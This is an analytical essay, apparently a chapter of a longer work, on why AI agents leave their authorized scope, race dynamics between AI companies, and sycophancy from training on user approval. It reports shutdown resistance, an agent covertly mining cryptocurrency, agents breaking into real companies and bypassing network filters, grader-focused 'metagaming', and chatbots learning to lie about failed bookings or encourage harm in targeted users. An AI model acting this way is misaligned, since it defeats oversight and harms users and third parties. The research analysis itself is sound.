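*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that some models interfered with being shut down even when explicitly told not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The rates varied a great deal with the wording, and the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where operators normally put their rules. A fixed desire to survive should be less sensitive to such details, although a weak desire that clear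 instructions can outweigh would also fit these results.

A case from training is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the development of an agent called ROME. The agent practised by running code in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be sealed off from everything else. The team reported that during training ROME diverted some of the available computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks called for.

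Instrumental convergence doesn't explain the mining well, even though turning computing power into money looks like the most literal example of resource-seeking on record. It is not clear how cryptocurrency would have helped ROME with its assignments, and mining took computing power away from its own training. The agent may have been carrying out a plan for later, or it may have reproduced something people often do with spare processors, much as the BioBlue models may have continued a pattern. Knowing whether the agent ever tried to keep or spend the proceeds would help distinguish these explanations.

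### Agents outside their scope in 2026

In the most serious public case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

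METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. This resembles the behavior of the o3 checkpoints in the first section, which kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed a grader would reward. It doesn't resemble a bid for money or lasting control. But the Hugging Face agents did acquire unauthorized access and information as a means to something connected with their task. The victim was a real company, so the harm was real whatever the agents believed about their situation.

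Anthropic has had cases similar to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly. Given the setup mistakes, unclear boundaries are a plausible part of the explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided evidence closer to a controlled measurement in September 2026. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests and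 outputs, were off during the tests of Astra, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

The difference between the models is also hard to interpret, because the figures count completed attacks, not attempts. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in a sixth of its attempts and the stronger one in three quarters. They would complete attacks in about 7% and 30% of runs, close to the reported figures, despite attempting them equally often. Comparing attempts would show whether Astra tried to leave its scope more often or just succeeded more often when it tried.

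The same kind of failure soon affected a product. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released another model with that version number, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The decision on Astra shows that a scope failure can lead a developer to abandon a launch, at least when the failure is found before release and a few months after a public embarrassment.

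### Four explanations

A system might leave its scope because it has a drive for resources or influence, because it pursues an assigned task too persistently, because its instructions were unclear, or because something about the test produced the behaviour. The first two causes can look identical while the system works, since a persistent system may also need more computing power or access to finish the task. They differ in how the system treats resources the task doesn't need.

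Three changes to a test would help separate the explanations. Researchers could let the agent finish its task while spare money, accounts or computing power remain within reach. They could state the boundary clearly and rank it above the task. Or they could remove every sign that the situation is a test. If there is only one cause, the behaviour should change roughly as follows.

| Cause | Task finished, resources within reach | Boundary clear and ranked first | No sign of a test |
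|---|---|---|---|
| Drive for resources | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Too much persistence | Stops | May continue | Continues |
| Unclear instructions | Mostly stops | Stops | Continues |
| Test artefact | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Stops |

The shutdown experiments come closest to testing a clear boundary. An instruction to allow shutdown removed most of o3's resistance, and stating explicitly that this instruction took priority removed the rest, which favours unclear instructions as the explanation. The models that kept resisting despite an explicit prohibition need another explanation. The most likely seems to be that they were persisting with an unfinished task, but the experiments don't rule out a wish to keep running.

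Persistence, aimed more at the score than at the work itself, also fits METR's account of the Hugging Face agents. If they had wanted influence in general, they probably would not have concentrated on the scorer. This explanation is only moderately reassuring, because an agent can break into a company to complete an ordinary assignment, just as the milk robot crossed the footbridge to fetch milk. The Hugging Face attack harmed a third party even if the agents did not want power.

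There is little evidence from the test with a finished task. The mining agent is the best candidate for a drive, because its tasks didn't require cryptocurrency, but the evidence is one report from one training process. In a better experiment, researchers would give an agent a single fault to fix in a program, confirm that the fault was gone, and then leave the agent with a working payment account and several unused hours. An agent that reported success and stopped would be doing what both companies ask. One that used the hours to recheck its repair would be wasteful, like the cautious broomstick, and one that opened further accounts would be much more worrying. The researchers would have to repeat this across many kinds of task, since an agent might have learned to stop only after fixing programs.

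Test artefacts can make a model look better than it is, as well as worse. OpenAI has published examples of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or train it. In a test of power-seeking that involved falsifying a survey, the model's reasoning focused on "whichever orientation will produce 'CORRECT'", and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A model that reasons this way might pass because it expects the examiner to reward restraint, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. OpenAI wants its models to avoid misaligned actions because they are aligned, and passing for this reason is little evidence that they are.

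Researchers therefore need evidence from conditions that resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method estimates how often undesired behaviour will occur once a model is in service. It avoids some of the weaknesses of invented test questions, which may not cover every kind of misbehaviour. But OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have nearly 500 cases of such behaviour daily, and the method couldn't measure how often they occur. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but a single break-in at another company can do serious harm.

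## Why competing companies build systems with open-ended goals

A developer that knows how to limit an AI system may still have commercial reasons not to. The usual argument that companies will build systems with open-ended goals has three premises: systems that pursue broad goals over long periods earn more than tools that answer questions, limits make such systems less useful, and companies that limit their systems anyway fall behind competitors that don't. The argument needs all three premises. For example, if limits didn't make systems less useful, competition would give companies no reason to remove them.

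### Agents and tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, suggested that advanced AI could be built as tools. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools, which only give advice, will lose in the market to agents, which act. A driver wants route advice only in order to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. Having a person approve each action also causes a larger share of the delay as the machine gets faster. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for a program's work and one for a person to check the result. Dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, its share takes about five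 minutes, and dropping the hour-long check makes the whole job about twelve times faster.

A person checking a program's work may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. This is good evidence about chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It is weaker evidence about business, where part of the checker's job is to notice when the program is pursuing the wrong goal. That part of the job matters more when the program is faster.

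Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. An agent can always match a tool by not acting, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But most of these choices concern the system's own learning. A program that picks its own training examples is an agent in this sense, yet it doesn't need a long-term goal in the outside world. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action.

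A tool could also become an agent without anyone intending it. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone who asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources he controls. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers that address global problems, argues in a 2026 essay that a chatbot can do only limited damage but also has limited economic value compared with a system that can pursue an open-ended goal like "make me money". He thinks this is why every major AI company is trying to build agents that excel at long-term goals.

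Gwern's argument doesn't establish that companies will build systems with open-ended goals, because an agent need not have one. For example, a company might want an agent to pay this month's 400 invoices. The agent has to log in to accounts, resolve discrepancies and send money without asking at every step, but it is finished once it has paid the last invoice. An agent told to make money is never finished. Customers may want both kinds, but evidence that they want agents for limited tasks doesn't show that they want agents with open-ended goals.

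Advocates on this question have mostly asserted that companies have an incentive to build agentic AI, without measuring how strong it is. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says laboratories make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, last edited in 2024, answers in one sentence that agentic systems are likely to be commercially desirable, but gives no figure.

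*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, conducted in May and June. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still the most widely scaled tool, at 47% of respondents, compared with about 20% for agents. As in the previous year, 37% of respondents attributed some of their company's operating profit to AI. About 20% said that running costs had constrained their use of AI.

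The flat profit figure shows that adoption can grow without a matching rise in the share of buyers who report a profit. It doesn't show that agents fail to pay for themselves, because it covers all uses of AI in companies of every size and relies on respondents' own estimates. The lack of a rise may not matter to developers for a while, since they earn money when customers use an agent, whether or not the customers benefit. Over several years it should matter, because customers tend to stop paying for things that don't help them.

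McKinsey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own, so a program that pays invoices would count. McKinsey's survey is therefore good evidence that large companies want to delegate work to AI, but it doesn't show how many want to give AI open-ended goals.

### What limits cost

The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Some experiments in earlier sections measured it on a small scale. In Overman and Bayati's text adventure, a moderate penalty didn't lower the model's score, while a strict one lowered it by about a quarter. In HarvestBench, sparing an animal usually used about 1% of a tank of fuel. The shutdown training that Cullen and colleagues tested didn't make agents worse at collecting coins in a life of a given length, although Thorstad's example of the 1,000-point coin shows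 how it could halve the total value of the coins an agent collects.

So a moderate limit can barely reduce a model's performance while a strict version of the same limit reduces it a lot. A limit can even improve performance. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a model with MONA, it earned less measured reward than a model trained without it but wrote better code. Customers who tried both models on real work would prefer the limited one, but its developer could still lose sales to customers who compared them by a score with the same flaws as the training reward.

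These experiments measured game points, coins, fuel and test results. They didn't measure what a commercial agent loses by refusing extra access or by reporting failure instead of getting around a safeguard. Anthropic (2026) says it introduced one set of safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no figure. Those safeguards include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Because the safeguards restrict what people can do with the model, their cost is a poor guide to the cost of limiting the model's goals.

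How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness probably depends heavily on the job. A limit on side effects makes an agent that pays invoices almost no less useful, because its customer never wanted it to do anything else. An agent told to make money loses some profit whenever a limit rules out a profitable action. The premise that limits make agents less useful is therefore most plausible for open-ended goals, where the evidence of demand is weakest.

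Safety work also takes resources before a product exists. Todd points out that a company can't use the same chips for alignment research and to make its models more capable. He cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" than be late to superintelligence. A company with that attitude would want to avoid even a small delay.

### The race model

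Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much care competing teams would take if the first to build a powerful AI gained a decisive advantage. In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point of utility if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

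Suppose there are five teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all begin with s = 0.8. One team considers lowering its safety to 0.79. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.004. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which costs 0.002. The cut is worth making, and the other teams reason in the same way. They keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

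0.005 × s = 0.002

This happens at s = 0.4, where the probability of disaster is 60%. Each team still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected utility has halved from 0.16 to 0.08. No team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

With two teams, each already has a one-in-two chance of winning, so the loss from the same cut is 0.005. The gain can't exceed that, because s can't exceed 1, so both teams keep full precautions. In general, when n teams have no information about capabilities, each chooses s = µ/(e × n), or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

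Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

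More information makes the race more dangerous because teams can then see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close contests. The strongest team always wins, but its safety level is just its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the second team could win by lowering its own to just under 0.1, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions.

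Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

In the model, if four teams choose s = 0.4 and a more careful fifth team chooses s = 1, the careful team wins about 3% of the time instead of 20%. The overall probability of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

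The model's results depend on strong assumptions. It has one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and nobody gets a warning before the disaster. But in reality several companies share the market, they release new models every few months, and they have had warnings from accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The model also leaves out customers, who might refuse to buy a dangerous product. It convincingly explains how companies that would all prefer to be careful could end up careless, but its percentages aren't estimates of any real risk.

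The result about information concerns what teams know about capability, and developers already publish many of their test scores. Knowing about a rival's precautions could have the opposite effect, because companies need that knowledge to agree on a common standard. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter protections against misuse and theft once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

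Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and many of the strictest measures are now among the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the one that stopped could no longer contribute much to making AI safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

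Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for easing its safety restrictions. It found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to implement some safeguards it expected to need. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". But an executive emphasised competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

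The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause that in the first version covered only an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it so that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. In a comment on that piece, one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment.

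Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. It does not promise to stop in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation in which the race model predicts the most danger.

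The race model doesn't support Anthropic's claim that its withdrawal would make the world less safe. If one of the five teams drops out, the remaining four choose s = 0.5 and the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. But the model assumes that all teams are equally inclined to take care, whereas Anthropic believes that it is more careful than its rivals and that its research and example make them safer. This could be true, since other companies did adopt similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first one. But Anthropic earns its income by continuing, so it is badly placed to judge whether everyone benefits from that.

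Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value its new public risk reports. They worry most that, with the pledge gone, releasing a model without adequate safeguards may do less reputational damage, and that other companies may weaken their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciated the honesty but concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

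The episode is strong evidence that a safety-minded company expected pausing alone to put it at a competitive disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that a pause would have had that effect, because Anthropic never paused under the old policy.

### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

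OpenAI went further in September, announcing that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

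No law required any of this, and Anthropic acted six months after it had dropped its pledge. The claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue is therefore too strong. But the pauses followed public incidents, the August ones lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Competition may still prevent a company from delaying for a year over a danger that its rivals dispute, even if it can stop for a few weeks to fix a fault that everyone has seen.

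### Other forces that favour limits

The more work customers delegate to agents, the more they want those agents to be reliable. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on each job. A customer who gives it one job a month and checks the result will hardly notice, but one who gives it 200 jobs a month without checking has an 87% chance of at least one serious mistake each month. The second customer has good reason to pay for spending caps, restricted access and a way to undo changes, even if they slow the agent down. Gwern concedes that fears of rare but very bad outcomes may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure toward agents to remain.

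Reliability protects the customer but not necessarily anyone else, since an agent may serve its owner well by harming a stranger. Legal liability could correct this by making developers pay for such harm. Suppose a limit on an agent costs its developer $2 million a year in lost sales and prevents a 1% annual chance of $500 million of harm to outsiders, which is an expected harm of $5 million a year. A developer that has to pay for the harm will adopt the limit because doing so saves an expected $3 million a year. Without liability, the developer will leave the limit out to avoid losing sales.

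Liability has two weaknesses as a remedy. A victim may have to show that the developer was at fault, which is difficult if, as *How to Count AIs* concluded, no human will know precisely what goals an AI agent has. A company also can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so one worth $100 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster as a $10 trillion one. Liability therefore works better against moderate harms with an identifiable cause than against the catastrophes that most worry safety researchers.

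A company's structure can give people without a financial stake some influence over its decisions. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's scaling policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Trust must also approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on comparing Anthropic's risks with existing ones. These arrangements didn't prevent the company from dropping its pause pledge. The people involved may have agreed with the reasons for dropping it, in which case the structure worked as intended but did not add a limit.

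Regulation has an advantage over all of these, because a rule that binds every competitor doesn't put any one of them behind. Anthropic notes that laws in California and New York and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Requiring a company to publish a plan is much weaker than requiring it to limit a system's goals or resources, but it makes companies' promises easier to compare. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes one company can't solve the problem, it should push harder for binding rules.

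### Promises between competitors

Companies can also try to agree among themselves. In the race with five teams, an agreement to keep s at 0.8 would give every team twice the expected utility it gets at 0.4. But any team could still gain by secretly lowering s to 0.79, so the agreement would need a way to detect small breaches.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to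 ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

Evaluators inside the companies could provide the evidence that conditional promises depend on. Anthropic, for example, can hardly match its competitors' precautions without knowing what they are. But agreeing to let evaluators in is much easier than agreeing to slow down, and the commitments Anthropic and OpenAI made cover only letting evaluators in.

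On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, which was enough to cause pauses in August and September. That risk depends on somebody noticing the breach, so the accord's value will depend largely on how much the auditors can see and publish.

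### Changing what the economy rewards

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that these measures start too late. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. In their view, people can't expect AI to serve human well-being if they build it in an economy that doesn't. They propose replacing optimisation with satisficing (seeking a good enough result rather than the best one), capping the resources that AI uses, favouring tools over agents, and turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. They also suggest an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

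They use "satisficing" differently from Herbert Simon, to mean that a system has to meet several thresholds at once, and that doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which an economy should stay above a floor for needs such as health and education and below a ceiling for environmental damage such as climate change.

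The ceiling improves on a bare minimum because it rules out meeting everyone's needs by using up the planet. However, the Doughnut would still leave the problem of the pink car if it were a powerful AI's objective. A maximizer could always try to become slightly more certain that everyone was inside the Doughnut, perhaps by taking control of food and power supplies. O'Neill and colleagues claim only that a disaster is harder to imagine with this objective than with maximizing GDP. That seems fair, since an objective with several floors and ceilings covers more of what people care about.

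A less convincing argument is that developing advanced AI in a growing economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. A company's aim is not the same as its model's goal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models not to value the company's revenue for its own sake. Commercial pressure can still shape a model through the behaviour that developers reward, but showing that it does requires evidence about particular kinds of training.

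Resource caps are the most practical part of the proposal. A government could restrict data centres' energy use or set a budget for computing power. Such a cap doesn't depend on an AI's goals, and companies that obey it don't fall behind if their competitors must obey it too. It would limit the scale of what systems can do, but a system could still exceed its authorized scope while staying under the cap.

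Removing the profit motive might do less than O'Neill and colleagues hope, since the result of the race model doesn't depend on it. The teams cut corners because each wants to be first and dislikes the thought of a rival winning, and five non-profit laboratories or five governments could feel the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that rivalry between the United States and China could lead to a race to the bottom on safety even if neither country sought profit. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. If they are right about China, the United States could take more care now at less risk of being overtaken than talk of a race implies.

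## User approval and engagement as training targets

A company that sells a chatbot wants people to like it and keep using it, so it records how they react and uses some of those records in training. Users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer uses many such ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. The developer then uses these predictions as the reward when training the chatbot.

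Usage data can also affect which version the company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. If it keeps launching the versions that people use most, it selects for whatever brings them back, even if it never trains on ratings.

Approval and engagement are easy to confuse with helping people. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, and it tells him he did nothing wrong. He shows approval if he presses thumbs up, and engagement if he comes back every evening to complain about her. Satisfaction on reflection is what he would say about the advice a month later, once he knew how things had turned out. Benefit is whether the advice made his life better, which he may never find out. The company can easily record approval and engagement, but it would need a follow-up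 survey to measure satisfaction on reflection and a controlled experiment to measure benefit. Better advice can even reduce engagement, since it might have ended the quarrel and the conversation on the first evening.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

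OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

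Giving user ratings more weight can change which answer training favors, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher (0.74 to 0.66) if user ratings make up a fifth of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher (0.75 to 0.65) if they make up half. The order flips once user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

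OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the new version. User approval was therefore both part of the training reward and a reason for the release.

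In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI's flattering update is good evidence that training on user approval can distort a model, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of income was responsible. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so a charity running a free chatbot would have had reason to use the same data. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, which suggests that flattery this obvious was not in its interest, though milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

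### Training on simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far this kind of training could go (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

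Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for acts such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage these acts. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

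Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them this encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

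Such a small group can have this effect because a model that can tell users apart can give each user the answer they prefer. Suppose every user rates the answer they prefer 0.9 and the other 0.1, and 2% of users prefer encouragement.

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.884 |
| Encourage only the susceptible 2% | 0.900 |

Targeting the 2% raises the average very little, but it doesn't lower scores from the other 98%, so training doesn't discourage it.

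The harmful behavior is also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

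The researchers found similar problems in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the ratings came from simulated users, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training will do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Sales, votes and attention

Thumbs-up ratings are only loosely connected to income. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on something closer to income by having them compete for customers. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated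 voters and social media posts for simulated readers.

The table gives the text-feedback results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate compares each trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether each text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
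|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. For example, the abstract's 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

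The results don't show that false claims won customers. Qwen made more false claims but sold hardly any more, and Llama attracted more readers with fewer false posts. El and Zou checked that the gain in persuasion was real for one model, Llama. People who compared its sales pitches from before and after training preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

False claims may spread partly because the simulated customers never received the product. In one pitch, the trained model said a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer who wanted silicone might return the case and write an angry review. Training on the customer's choice alone would not penalize the claim the way training that counted returns would.

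### How flattery affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models flatter users and how flattery affects people. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

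In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received affirmation felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The comparison model's disapproval may account for some of the difference.

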